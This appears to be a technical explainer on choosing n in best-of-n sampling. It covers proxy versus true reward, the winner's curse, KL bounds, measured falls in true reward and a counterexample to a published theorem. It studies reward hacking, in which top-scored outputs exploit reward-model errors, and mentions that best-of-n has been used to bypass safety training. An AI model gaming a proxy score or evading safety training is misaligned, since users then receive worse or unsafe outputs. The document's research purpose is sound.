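# Choosing the number of samples in best-of-n when the true reward eventually falls

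## Best-of-n sampling, proxy rewards and true rewards

Best-of-n sampling is a way to improve a language model's output without retraining the model. The model writes n responses to the same prompt, a second model gives each response a numerical score, and the user receives the response with the highest score. This works as long as high-scoring responses are good. However, scores contain errors, and a larger n creates more chances of finding a response whose score is too high. As n grows, the quality of the returned response can therefore rise and then fall, while its score keeps rising.

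### The algorithm

The language model that writes the responses is the reference model. It generates text by random sampling, so the same prompt usually yields a different response on each call. For a given prompt, best-of-n has three steps:

1. Draw n responses from the reference model, each independently of the others.
2. Score every response with a reward model.
3. Return the response with the highest score, breaking any tie at random.

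A reward model is typically a language model fine-tuned on pairs of responses that people compared, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. A general-purpose language model instructed to grade answers can replace it. With n = 1, best-of-n sampling is the same as sampling from the reference model.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models with human preferences, includes a worked example in which one prompt's four responses score 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. Best-of-4 returns the third response. With only the first two draws, the second would have been returned. Another draw can raise the highest score or leave it unchanged, as the fourth does here, but cannot lower it.

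Best-of-n sampling needs only samples and scores, so it is practical for a company that uses a model through a paid interface and cannot change its weights. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, give the example of a car manufacturer that wants to adapt a third party's in-car assistant using feedback from drivers. The procedure takes roughly n times as much computation as generating a single answer, although the n calls can run in parallel. According to Lambert, related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

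Developers use the same selection step in training. In rejection sampling, they generate many responses, keep the top-scoring ones and fine-tune the model on them. Lambert lists WebGPT and the Llama 2 chat models among the systems built this way. Researchers also use best-of-n as a standard baseline for other methods that use extra computation at inference. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which attackers used best-of-n to get past a model's safety training.

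### Proxy reward and true reward

The reward model's score is the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality the user wants, such as the correctness of a proof or the helpfulness or safety of a reply. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap between the two rewards to a shortage of good human labels and the difficulty of turning goals like helpfulness into numbers.

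The true reward is usually unavailable when a sample is selected, since otherwise it could be used for the selection. Researchers measure it afterwards, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or by running tests on a program. Open-ended writing has no such check, so researchers often treat one good reward model as the "gold" standard and train weaker proxies on its judgements. Khalaf and colleagues did this with AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, and with proxies of only 44 million parameters. Because the gold model is itself a proxy for human opinion, these experiments show how a weak scorer differs from a stronger one but give only indirect evidence of how either differs from human opinion.

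Suppose that Lambert's four responses have the true rewards in the third column below, which are invented for the illustration.

| Draw | Proxy reward | True reward | Returned if sampling stops here | Its proxy reward | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | draw 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | draw 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | draw 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | draw 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

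The third draw raises the proxy reward of the returned response from 0.5 to 0.8 but cuts its true reward from 0.7 to 0.4. A single run is weak evidence, because another set of four draws might have the opposite result. The choice of n should therefore depend on the average over many runs. We call this average V(n), the expected true reward of the response that best-of-n returns.

### The winner's curse

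The underlying problem also occurs in auctions. When several bidders estimate the value of the same item, the winner is likely to be whoever overestimated it the most. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the problem extends to any choice made by comparing estimates. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average for its own option, the chosen option should on average turn out worse than its estimate.

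Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best; they may be the same.

- B's true value is at least as high as A's. So A's estimate minus A's true value is at least A's estimate minus B's true value.
- A's estimate is at least as high as B's. So the latter difference is at least B's estimate minus B's true value.
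- B's estimate is unbiased, so its error averages zero. The overestimate of A therefore averages zero or more.

The size of the effect depends on how many options there are and how much they differ. Smith and Winkler, whose calculations Ben-Haim reproduces, first assume that all the options are equally good and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The expected overestimate is then 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten, and it keeps growing at a slowing rate. The overestimate is smaller when the options really differ. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, it drops from 0.85 to 0.22, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

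For best-of-n, the responses differ in quality and a single reward model scores them all. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the overestimate for this case, with normal distributions throughout:

overestimate = √(error variance × (1 − reliability)) × m(n)

Here m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables (the 0.56, 0.85 and so on above), and reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality. If a reward model's errors vary as much as true quality does, each with variance 1, reliability is one half. With n = 4, the winning score is on average 1.46 above the mean score, of which 0.73 is true quality and 0.73 is error. With n = 10, it is on average 2.18 above the mean, again split equally between true quality and error.

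In this example, both the overestimate and the true quality of the winner grow with n. The winner's curse makes the proxy reward a poor forecast of what the user will get, but it does not by itself make V(n) fall. V(n) falls only if responses at the very top of the ranking are worse on average than responses somewhat further down.

Smith and Winkler proposed correcting each estimate by combining it with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme values towards the middle. This makes forecasts more realistic but helps less with best-of-n. If the same prior and the same size of error apply to every response to a prompt, the correction leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so best-of-n still selects the same response.

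### The proxy quantile

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score, or applying any other strictly increasing function to them, doesn't change which response it returns. We can therefore replace a response's raw score with its proxy quantile u, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. A response with u = 0.99 outscores 99% of the reference model's responses to that prompt.

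Assume that scores vary continuously, so that ties have probability zero. A single random response from the reference model then has a u spread evenly between 0 and 1: by definition, 30% of responses have a u below 0.3, 80% have a u below 0.8, and so on. Best-of-n returns the highest u among n independent draws. That maximum is below some value t only if all n draws are below t, which happens with probability t × t × … × t = tⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density of the selected quantile:

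density at u = n u^(n−1)

For n = 1 the density is 1 everywhere. For larger n it rises steeply towards u = 1, where it equals n, so best-of-n makes the highest-scoring responses up to n times as likely as they are under the reference model. With n = 64, every response below about the 94th percentile becomes less likely.

The formula yields the following figures.

| n | Average u of the returned response | Chance that u is above 0.90 | Chance that u is above 0.99 |
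|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.800 | 34% | 4% |
| 16 | 0.941 | 81% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.985 | 99.9% | 47% |
| 256 | 0.996 | over 99.9% | 92% |

At n = 64, then, about half the selection mass lies above the 99th percentile. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whether or Where?* that this limits what the usual tests of reward models can show. Those tests, such as the share of response pairs that a model ranks correctly, average over the whole range of responses, so a defect confined to the top 1% barely changes the result. Yet that defect affects almost half of the responses that best-of-64 returns and nine-tenths of those that best-of-256 returns, compared with one in twenty-five at n = 4. A good benchmark result is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to use with a large n.

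### KL divergence from the reference model

Researchers usually measure how far selection has moved the output away from the reference model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of ln(p/q) over responses from the selected distribution, where p is a response's probability under selection and q is its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Beirami and colleagues explain that a small KL divergence is desirable because a model that stays close to its reference largely keeps the reference's abilities.

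For best-of-n the standard value is

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is 0.64 for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 4.55 for n = 256. Doubling n adds 0.19 when n goes from 1 to 2 and 0.57 when it goes from 4 to 8, and the increase never reaches log 2, about 0.69, so the divergence grows slowly compared with the compute needed for sampling. The reward model does not appear in the formula, so a scorer that assigned random numbers would produce the same divergence as an excellent one. The divergence therefore measures how hard the rule selects, but not whether it selects well.

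The expression is exact only when there are infinitely many possible responses, no two responses share a score, and the distribution function of the scores is continuous and strictly increasing (Mroueh, 2024, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*). Language models have a finite set of responses in practice, and for them the expression is an upper bound. Many papers used it as if it were always exact.

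The bound is looser for some tasks than for others. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, for any n. The formula gives 3.17 at n = 64 and grows without limit. They also prove that the formula's error, its difference from the true divergence, is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the model's most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 64 is below 0.01. The formula is therefore accurate for long free-form answers at moderate n, but can be badly wrong for yes-or-no questions.

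### The hacking threshold and the two ways to respond

Reward hacking means that stronger selection on the proxy reward lowers the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues define it for any selection rule with a parameter, such as n in best-of-n, that raises both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence as it increases. Hacking occurs if there is a parameter value beyond which the expected true reward is always lower than at that value, while the proxy reward and divergence keep rising. They call the largest such value the hacking threshold. But on a steadily falling curve, every later point also meets this condition, so "largest" cannot be quite what they intend. They look for the threshold at the peak of the expected true reward, so for best-of-n it is more useful to read the threshold as the n at which V(n) is highest before it declines.

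The threshold depends on the combination of reference model, reward model, true reward and set of prompts. Changing any of these can move it, and some combinations have no threshold. Observing the proxy reward is not enough to locate the threshold, because the proxy reward rises both before and after the true reward peaks, as Schweisthal and colleagues found on a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

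A practitioner who suspects such a peak can still use best-of-n but needs to choose n well. Schweisthal and colleagues do this by estimating V(n) for a range of candidate values from logged responses whose true rewards are known. The method is simple to use because only n changes when sampling. But it needs some measurements of true reward, and the chosen n may not suit a new reward model.

The alternative is to change the selection rule so that a large n does less harm. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a variant of best-of-n that provably removes reward hacking when success is measured by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that the selected response wins. Other rules choose at random among the candidates, with better odds for higher scores, or randomize the number of candidates. A new rule often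 adds a parameter that must also be set. Soft best-of-n, for instance, has both n and an inverse temperature, which governs how strongly the choice favours high scores, and Khalaf and colleagues concede that the pair can be difficult to set in practice. Given a sample of responses with proxy and true rewards, their tuning method finds n for ordinary best-of-n, or the corresponding parameter for either of two randomized rules.

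## Measured cases in which more samples lowered the true reward

Researchers have measured falls in V(n) since at least 2021, in mathematics, instruction following and code. The falls differ a great deal in where they begin and how much they cost, and many measured curves have none. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, an imperfect proxy reward does not by itself force the curve into one shape. Four outcomes call for different choices of n:

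- V(n) rises to a peak and then falls. The best n is the one at the peak.
- V(n) falls from the start. The best choice is n = 1, which means not using the reward model at all.
- V(n) levels off. A larger n does no harm but wastes computation.
- V(n) is still rising at the largest n tested. A larger n may be better, but a fall may also begin beyond the tested range.

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) use theory to derive another curve for questions with right and wrong answers, one that dips before it rises.

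A plateau is hard to tell from a shallow fall. Measured curves are noisy, so the highest measured point often comes before the largest n even when the true curve is flat. Picking that point as the peak also overstates the loss that follows, which is the winner's curse again. Gui and colleagues therefore count a fall only if the 95% confidence interval for the loss between the peak and the largest n is entirely above zero, with the interval adjusted for having picked the peak from the data. We call such a fall "supported".

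### An early case in school mathematics

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model of the same size, the verifier, on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, the verifier's estimate was the proxy reward and the correctness of the final answer was the true reward.

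Accuracy improved as the number of solutions per problem grew to 400, and then declined. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a longer search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They discuss the decline but don't quantify it. It had little effect on their work because most of their experiments used n = 100, which gave most of the benefit with modest computation.

Accuracy was higher when several top-ranked solutions voted on the final answer than when only the top-ranked one was used. The best number of voters was 3 to 5 with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which uses more recent reward models, also shows accuracy on GSM8K rising and then falling as the number of samples grows.

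### A formula for the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the curve in much more detail. Human judgements on so many responses would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. The experiment had four steps:

1. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses to the same instruction.
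2. The gold model marked the better response in each pair, for 100,000 pairs in total.
3. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons.
4. They ran best-of-n with each proxy and recorded the gold score of the returned response.

They scaled the gold scores so that unselected responses had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As n grew, the average gold score first rose and then fell, and the following formula fitted it well:

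R(d) = d(a − b d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and R is the average gold score. The coefficient a sets how fast the score rises at first, and b sets how quickly further selection reduces that gain. Both coefficients depend on the proxy reward model.

The slope of this curve is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b). The score at that point is a²/(4b). (One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) To find the corresponding n, we square the distance to get the KL divergence and use the standard formula for best-of-n:

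log n − (n − 1)/n = (a/(2b))²

For n above about 20 the second term is close to 1, so n is approximately exp(1 + (a/(2b))²).

Gao and colleagues show their fitted coefficients only in graphs, so we take a = 1 and b = 0.25 as an illustration. The gold score then peaks at 1 when d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4. The approximation gives n = exp(5), or about 148, and the exact equation gives about 147.

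| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is very flat around its peak. Sixteen samples achieve 90% of the maximum gain, and going from 147 to 1,000 samples loses only 5% of it. The score would not return to its starting value until n reached about 24 million. If real coefficients are similar, wasted computation is a bigger problem than lost quality when n is too large.

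The position of the peak, however, is very sensitive to the coefficients, because n depends exponentially on the square of a/b. Changing b from 0.25 to 0.30 moves the peak from 147 to 43, and changing it to 0.20 moves the peak to about 1,400. Using n = 147 in either case would still give 96% of the maximum gain. An estimate of the best n can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten without much harm, provided that the curve has this form.

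Gao and colleagues tested the form by extrapolation. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, which makes the second experiment a real prediction. They also varied the models and the data:

- Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so selection eroded the gain more slowly.
- More comparison data gave higher gold scores and less of a fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.
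- A reference model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and therefore at almost the same n.

The curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters returned the correct answer, "A sponge", at n = 10, with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it returned a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34, and at n = 30,000 a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The proxy score rose throughout.

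### Unit tests that pass wrong programs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied sampling programs until one passes a set of unit tests or the attempts run out. Unlike a reward model, which ranks responses, a unit test only accepts or rejects a program. They used the tests of HumanEval, a set of Python tasks, to accept programs, and the larger hidden test suite of HumanEval+ to check whether the accepted programs were correct. A false positive is a program that passes the first set of tests but fails the second.

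On a single task, more attempts cannot lower the accuracy of this procedure. Another attempt matters only if every earlier one has failed, and in that case there was no correct answer to lose. If the tests never reject a correct program, as Stroebl and colleagues assume, then

accuracy after K attempts = precision × (1 − (1 − pass rate)^K)

where precision is the share of passing programs that are correct. Suppose that a quarter of programs pass and 80% of those are correct. Accuracy is 20% with one attempt, 55% with four and 79% with sixteen, and it never exceeds 80%. This is a plateau. Best-of-n has the same curve if the score is simply pass or fail and ties are broken at random.

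Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produce false positives at a higher rate, which limits how much they gain from more attempts. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

The true reward falls only if a wrong program is worth less than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, no answer a value of 0, and a false positive a value of −c. A passing program then has positive expected value only if precision, the share of passing programs that are correct, exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 80% for c = 4. The first few attempts tend to solve the easy tasks. Passing programs for the harder tasks that remain are more often wrong, so precision eventually drops below this threshold.

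With 200 programs per task and c = 4, the best number of attempts was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. When the cost was high enough, it was best not to attempt a solution. False positives increased sharply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, which had a much higher best number of attempts when c was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

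These small numbers do not apply to ordinary best-of-n, because they depend on the option of returning nothing. If the procedure always returns a program, its average value V(n) is (1 + c) × accuracy − c, which peaks at the same n as accuracy regardless of the penalty c for wrong answers.

### How common falls are on public data

The studies described so far each cover a few models. To find out how common the problem is, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public dataset of responses whose correctness is known. It covers five tasks: competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+) and instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval). Each task has about 500 prompts, with 32 responses per prompt. Four language models released in 2024 generated the responses, and thirteen reward models scored them,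 giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

For each combination of reward model and task, Gui and colleagues compared how often the four highest-scoring responses to a prompt were correct with the average for all 32. In 6 of the 65 combinations (9%), the top four were correct less often than the average, so choosing from them was worse than choosing at random. All six were on MBPP+, which means the problem affected 6 of the 13 reward models on code and none of the 52 combinations on other tasks.

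The table gives the details. The loss is the drop in the share of correct programs between the peak and n = 32.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Peak n | Loss by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 points |
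| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 points |

With Eurus-7B, the true reward rises to a peak and then falls, and the confidence interval for the fall is 1.8 to 10.0 points. Skywork-Llama-8B's curve has the same shape, but the evidence for its fall is weaker. The curves for the other four reward models fall from the start, and these include the largest losses. One of the four, Nemotron-340B, is by far the largest of the six reward models, so size alone did not prevent the fall. Gui and colleagues chose a cap on n using half of the data and tested it on the other half. The gains for Eurus-7B, Nemotron-340B, InternLM2-7B and Starling-7B remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing.

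The second column largely explains why some curves start to fall at once. Let p be the probability that a single response is correct, and q the probability that a correct response outscores an incorrect one. With two samples, best-of-n returns a correct response if both are correct, or if one is correct and has the higher score. So V(2) = p² + 2p(1 − p)q, and

V(2) − V(1) = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

The second sample helps only if q is above one half, as Yano and colleagues also state. In the table, the two reward models with accuracy above 50% peak at n = 2, and the four below 50% peak at n = 1. This exact agreement was not guaranteed, because the formula applies to one prompt and the table averages over many. It means that an ordinary test of pairwise accuracy on the same task would have given reason to avoid those four reward models.

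The top-ranked wrong programs were about 13% longer than the rest, and more likely to be valid Python and to contain a docstring (a description of what a function does). This is consistent with reward models favouring a polished appearance, although Gui and colleagues stress that these are only correlations.

The result also depends on which model wrote the programs. The four responses that Eurus-7B ranked highest beat the average by 13 points when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but fell 12.7 points short when Claude 3 Haiku did. For the other five reward models, the difference from the average also changed sign between the two program-writing models, so a reward model cannot be called safe or unsafe for code in general. Averages can hide falls in other fields too. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports large falls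 in selected tasks with deliberately flawed verifiers, although the average over 60 cases improved slightly.

Two checks support the division between code and the other tasks. As a control, Gui and colleagues included a crude scorer based on response length. It had a harmful top on all five tasks, so the method can detect the problem outside code. When they repeated the comparison with the top two responses instead of the top four, all six combinations remained harmful, and one on GPQA became harmful too.

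With 32 responses per prompt, the data cannot show a peak like the one Cobbe and colleagues found at 400. The language models also date from 2024, and much stronger models now write code. Their mistakes may be easier or harder for a reward model to detect, so the rate of 6 in 65 is not a reliable estimate for current systems.

### Larger samples and newer reward models

In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues raised the limit to 256 responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the 500 problems of MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. Four reward models scored the answers: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, released in 2025, and Tulu-3 8B from 2024.

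When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none of the eight curves showed a statistically supported fall. One was highest at n = 256. The other seven reached their highest measured point between n = 12 and n = 160 and then fell by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points, but the confidence interval for every loss included zero. These curves are best read as plateaus. All four GSM8K curves reached their highest point by n = 24, so most of the 256 samples brought no measurable benefit.

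This is consistent with the earlier decline on GSM8K, which began only after 400 samples. It suggests that a few dozen samples can be enough for checkable mathematics with reasonably recent reward models, and that drawing somewhat more uses extra computation without lowering accuracy.

### The effect of the input format

The same experiment produced one clear fall, when Gui and colleagues changed the reward model's input. They rescored the same MATH-500 answers in three other formats. In the answer-only format, the reward model received only the answer, as if a user had written it. In the masked format, "[Question omitted]" replaced the question, and the answer remained the assistant's reply. In the shuffled format, each answer followed a question from a different problem.

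For Tulu-3 8B the results were as follows.

| Input | Pairs ranked correctly | Peak n | Loss by n = 256 | Supported fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | 64 | 0.5 points | no |
| Answer only | 58.1% | 4 | 6.0 points | yes |
| Masked question | 69.8% | 96 | 0.8 points | no |
| Shuffled question | 61.3% | 16 | 1.0 points | no |

Hiding the question does not alone explain why the peak moved from 64 samples to 4. The masked format hides the question just as completely, yet the peak still comes late and the true reward no longer falls after it.

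The answer-only format removed the question and moved the answer from the assistant's turn to the user's. Reward models are trained on conversations in which they judge the assistant's reply, so an answer in the user's turn is an unfamiliar kind of input. Moving the answer is the more likely cause, but the experiment does not prove it, because no condition moved the answer while keeping the question.

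The answers that Tulu-3 8B ranked highest in the answer-only format were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations, and were less likely to have a final answer the grading program could extract. A preference for long answers therefore cannot explain this fall.

The damage was specific to that combination of reward model and task. With the largest Skywork model, the true reward was still at its highest at n = 256 when the model was given only the answers. On GSM8K, the answer-only format produced no supported fall for any of the four reward models. An early peak can therefore come from a conversation format that differs from the one the reward model was trained on, so it is worth checking the format before concluding that n must be small.

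## What decides whether and where the true reward peaks

V(n) falls when the responses at the very top of the proxy ranking are worse than those a little lower. An exact formula links V(n) to response quality at each level of that ranking. We can use it to see why V(n) peaks and how far to trust measurements.

### The quantile reward curve

The quantile reward curve Q(u) is the average true reward of responses whose proxy quantile is u. Q(0.99), for example, is the average true reward of responses that outscore 99% of the reference model's responses to the same prompt. Q would be flat if the reward model gave random scores, and it would never fall if the reward model ranked responses perfectly.

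The quantile of the response that best-of-n returns has density n u^(n−1), and the average true reward at that quantile is Q(u). V(n) is therefore the average of Q with this density as the weight:

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du

Khalaf and colleagues used this formula in 2025, and Gui and colleagues based their analysis on it. As n grows, V(n) approaches the value of Q at the top of the ranking. The formula also holds for an average over prompts if Q is averaged over the same prompts.

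As a running example, take a reward model that ranks responses well up to the 95th percentile and fails completely above it:

- Q(u) = u for u up to 0.95
- Q(u) = 0 for u above 0.95

The integral then has a simple solution:

V(n) = n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1)

| n | Average proxy quantile | Chance of returning one of the bad top 5% | V(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 5% | 0.451 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 10% | 0.572 |
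| 3 | 0.750 | 14% | 0.611 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 19% | 0.619 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 23% | 0.613 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 34% | 0.560 |
| 14 | 0.933 | 51% | 0.432 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 92% | 0.072 |

The proxy quantile rises throughout, while the true reward peaks at n = 4. From n = 14 on, best-of-n is worse than a single random response. Even at n = 4, almost one in five returned responses has the defect and is worthless. Fewer samples would reduce that share, but the loss of quality among the other responses would outweigh the gain.

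### The value of one more sample

A new sample changes the outcome only if it outscores the current winner. If the current winner has quantile a and the new sample has a higher quantile b, the average true reward changes by Q(b) − Q(a), the sum of the small changes in Q between a and b.

For any level u, the new sample jumps across it if two things happen. The incumbent must be below u, which has probability uⁿ because all n earlier samples must be below u. The new sample must be above u, which has probability 1 − u. Adding up the changes in Q, each weighted by the chance of jumping across it, gives

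V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ (1 − u) dQ(u)

Here dQ(u) is the change in Q over a very short interval at u, and a sudden jump counts with its full height.

In the running example, Q rises steadily up to 0.95 and then drops by 0.95 at once. On average, the fourth sample gains 0.049 from the rising part and loses 0.041 from jumping over the drop, a net gain of 0.008. The fifth gains 0.032 and loses 0.039, so it makes the result worse.

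The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1). After 4 samples, the effect of drawing another depends most on how Q changes near the 80th percentile, and after 99 samples, near the 99th. By then, most of the reward model's ranking is irrelevant to whether to draw another sample.

### The claim that V(n) turns at most once

Khalaf and colleagues' "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem covers any selection rule whose parameter shifts probability towards higher-scored responses in a sufficiently regular way. They show that best-of-n meets the theorem's conditions. According to the theorem, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point as the parameter changes. They distinguish four possible regimes by the slope of the true reward at the two ends of the ranking.

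| Regime | Expected true reward as selection gets stronger | Slope at u = 0 | Slope at u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises throughout | zero or positive | zero or positive |
| Reward hacking | rises, then falls | positive | negative |
| Reward grokking | falls, then rises | negative | positive |
| Immediate decline | falls throughout | zero or negative | zero or negative |

If the theorem were true, finding the best n would be easy, because any peak would be the only one. But it is false, as a simple counterexample shows. Let the true reward be 1 for u between 0.5 and 0.9, 1 again for u above 0.999, and 0 everywhere else. Then

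V(n) = 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

| n | V(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.401 |
| 3 | 0.607 |
| 10 | 0.358 |
| 45 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 |

V(n) peaks at n = 3, falls to a minimum at n = 45 and then rises towards 1, so it changes direction twice. Rounding off the sharp steps very slightly would barely change V(n), so the theorem would still fail if the true reward were required to be smooth.

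The mistake is in how the proof uses a classical result on "variation-diminishing" kernels. That result concerns a fixed function of u, averaged with weights that depend on a parameter such as n. If the weights are regular enough, the average changes sign no more often as n varies than the function does as u varies. Khalaf and colleagues apply it to the derivative of V(n), which they write as the average of

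true reward × (1/n + ln u)

For each n, this function changes sign at most once, from negative to positive. However, the classical result does not apply, because the function depends on n. The bracket changes sign at u = e^(−1/n), which is 0.37 for n = 1 and 0.98 for n = 45.

The classical result also preserves the order of the signs, which is another indication that the argument proves too much. A derivative with one sign change would have to go from negative to positive, so V(n) could have a minimum but never the peak that the theorem is meant to explain.

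Khalaf and colleagues repeat the claim in their NeurIPS 2025 slides, where they state it informally for any "greedy" method, meaning one that becomes more likely to choose high-scoring responses as its parameter increases. They conclude that if there is at most one maximum, one can search for it. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, does this by looking for a point where the derivative is zero. In the counterexample, such a search could end near n = 3 or near n = 45, the worst choice in the table.

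A mixture of two ordinary kinds of prompt can produce the same shape as the counterexample. Suppose that on half the prompts only responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles are good, and on the other half only the top 0.1% are. V(n) rises to a single peak and then falls on the first half, and it rises throughout on the second. The average over all prompts is exactly half of the values in the table, so it has the same two turning points.

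The slopes of Q at the two ends do not reliably identify the regime either. Suppose Q rises linearly from 0 at u = 0 to 1 at u = 0.1, then falls linearly to 0 at u = 1. Its slope is positive at the bottom and negative at the top, which is the condition for reward hacking. Yet V(1) is 0.50, V(2) is 0.37, and V(n) keeps falling after that. If n could be any positive number, V(n) would peak below n = 1, but best-of-n needs at least one sample.

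### What the shape of Q guarantees

Gui and colleagues prove a weaker statement that is correct: V(n) has no more turning points than Q. If it has equally many, its rises and falls come in the same order. Three consequences matter for choosing n:

- If Q never falls, V(n) never falls.
- If Q has a single peak, V(n) has at most one peak. That peak is at a finite n if Q falls steadily at the top of the ranking.
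- If Q has several turning points, V(n) may have as many, so a local peak may not be the best n.

The counterexample fits this result. Its Q rises, falls and rises again, and V(n) does the same. The straight-line example shows why the theorem gives only a maximum number of turns, since its Q turns once and V(n) doesn't turn at all.

Their proof uses the formula for the value of one more sample. The variation-diminishing argument is now valid because the weights uⁿ(1 − u) depend on n but the changes in Q do not. When Q has a single peak, there is also a short direct proof. Let u* be the quantile at which Q peaks. Dividing the value of the next sample by u*ⁿ doesn't change its sign, but it gives each gain and loss a factor of (u/u*)ⁿ. As n grows, this factor shrinks for the gains, which all come from below u*, and grows for the losses, which all come from above it. Once the losses outweigh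 the gains, they therefore do so for every larger n. If V(n) is known exactly, it is then safe to stop at the first n where another sample doesn't help.

Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for measured curves. If a researcher has K scored responses per prompt and computes the average result of drawing n of them without replacement, every turn in the resulting curve requires a turn in the average true reward by rank. The calculation therefore cannot create a false peak, although noise in the data can, because an unlucky set of responses also produces turns in the reward by rank.

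In their experiment with Tulu-3 8B on competition mathematics, when the reward model was given both the question and the answer, its top 1% of answers were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than the average answer. When it was given only the answer, its top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average, which put the top of Q below the average. This answer-only format produced the one supported fall.

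Gui and colleagues also suggest a rule for relating the peak of V(n) to the turn in Q. Since the weight on Q's changes is largest at u = n/(n + 1), a turn at quantile u* should matter most at

n = u*/(1 − u*)

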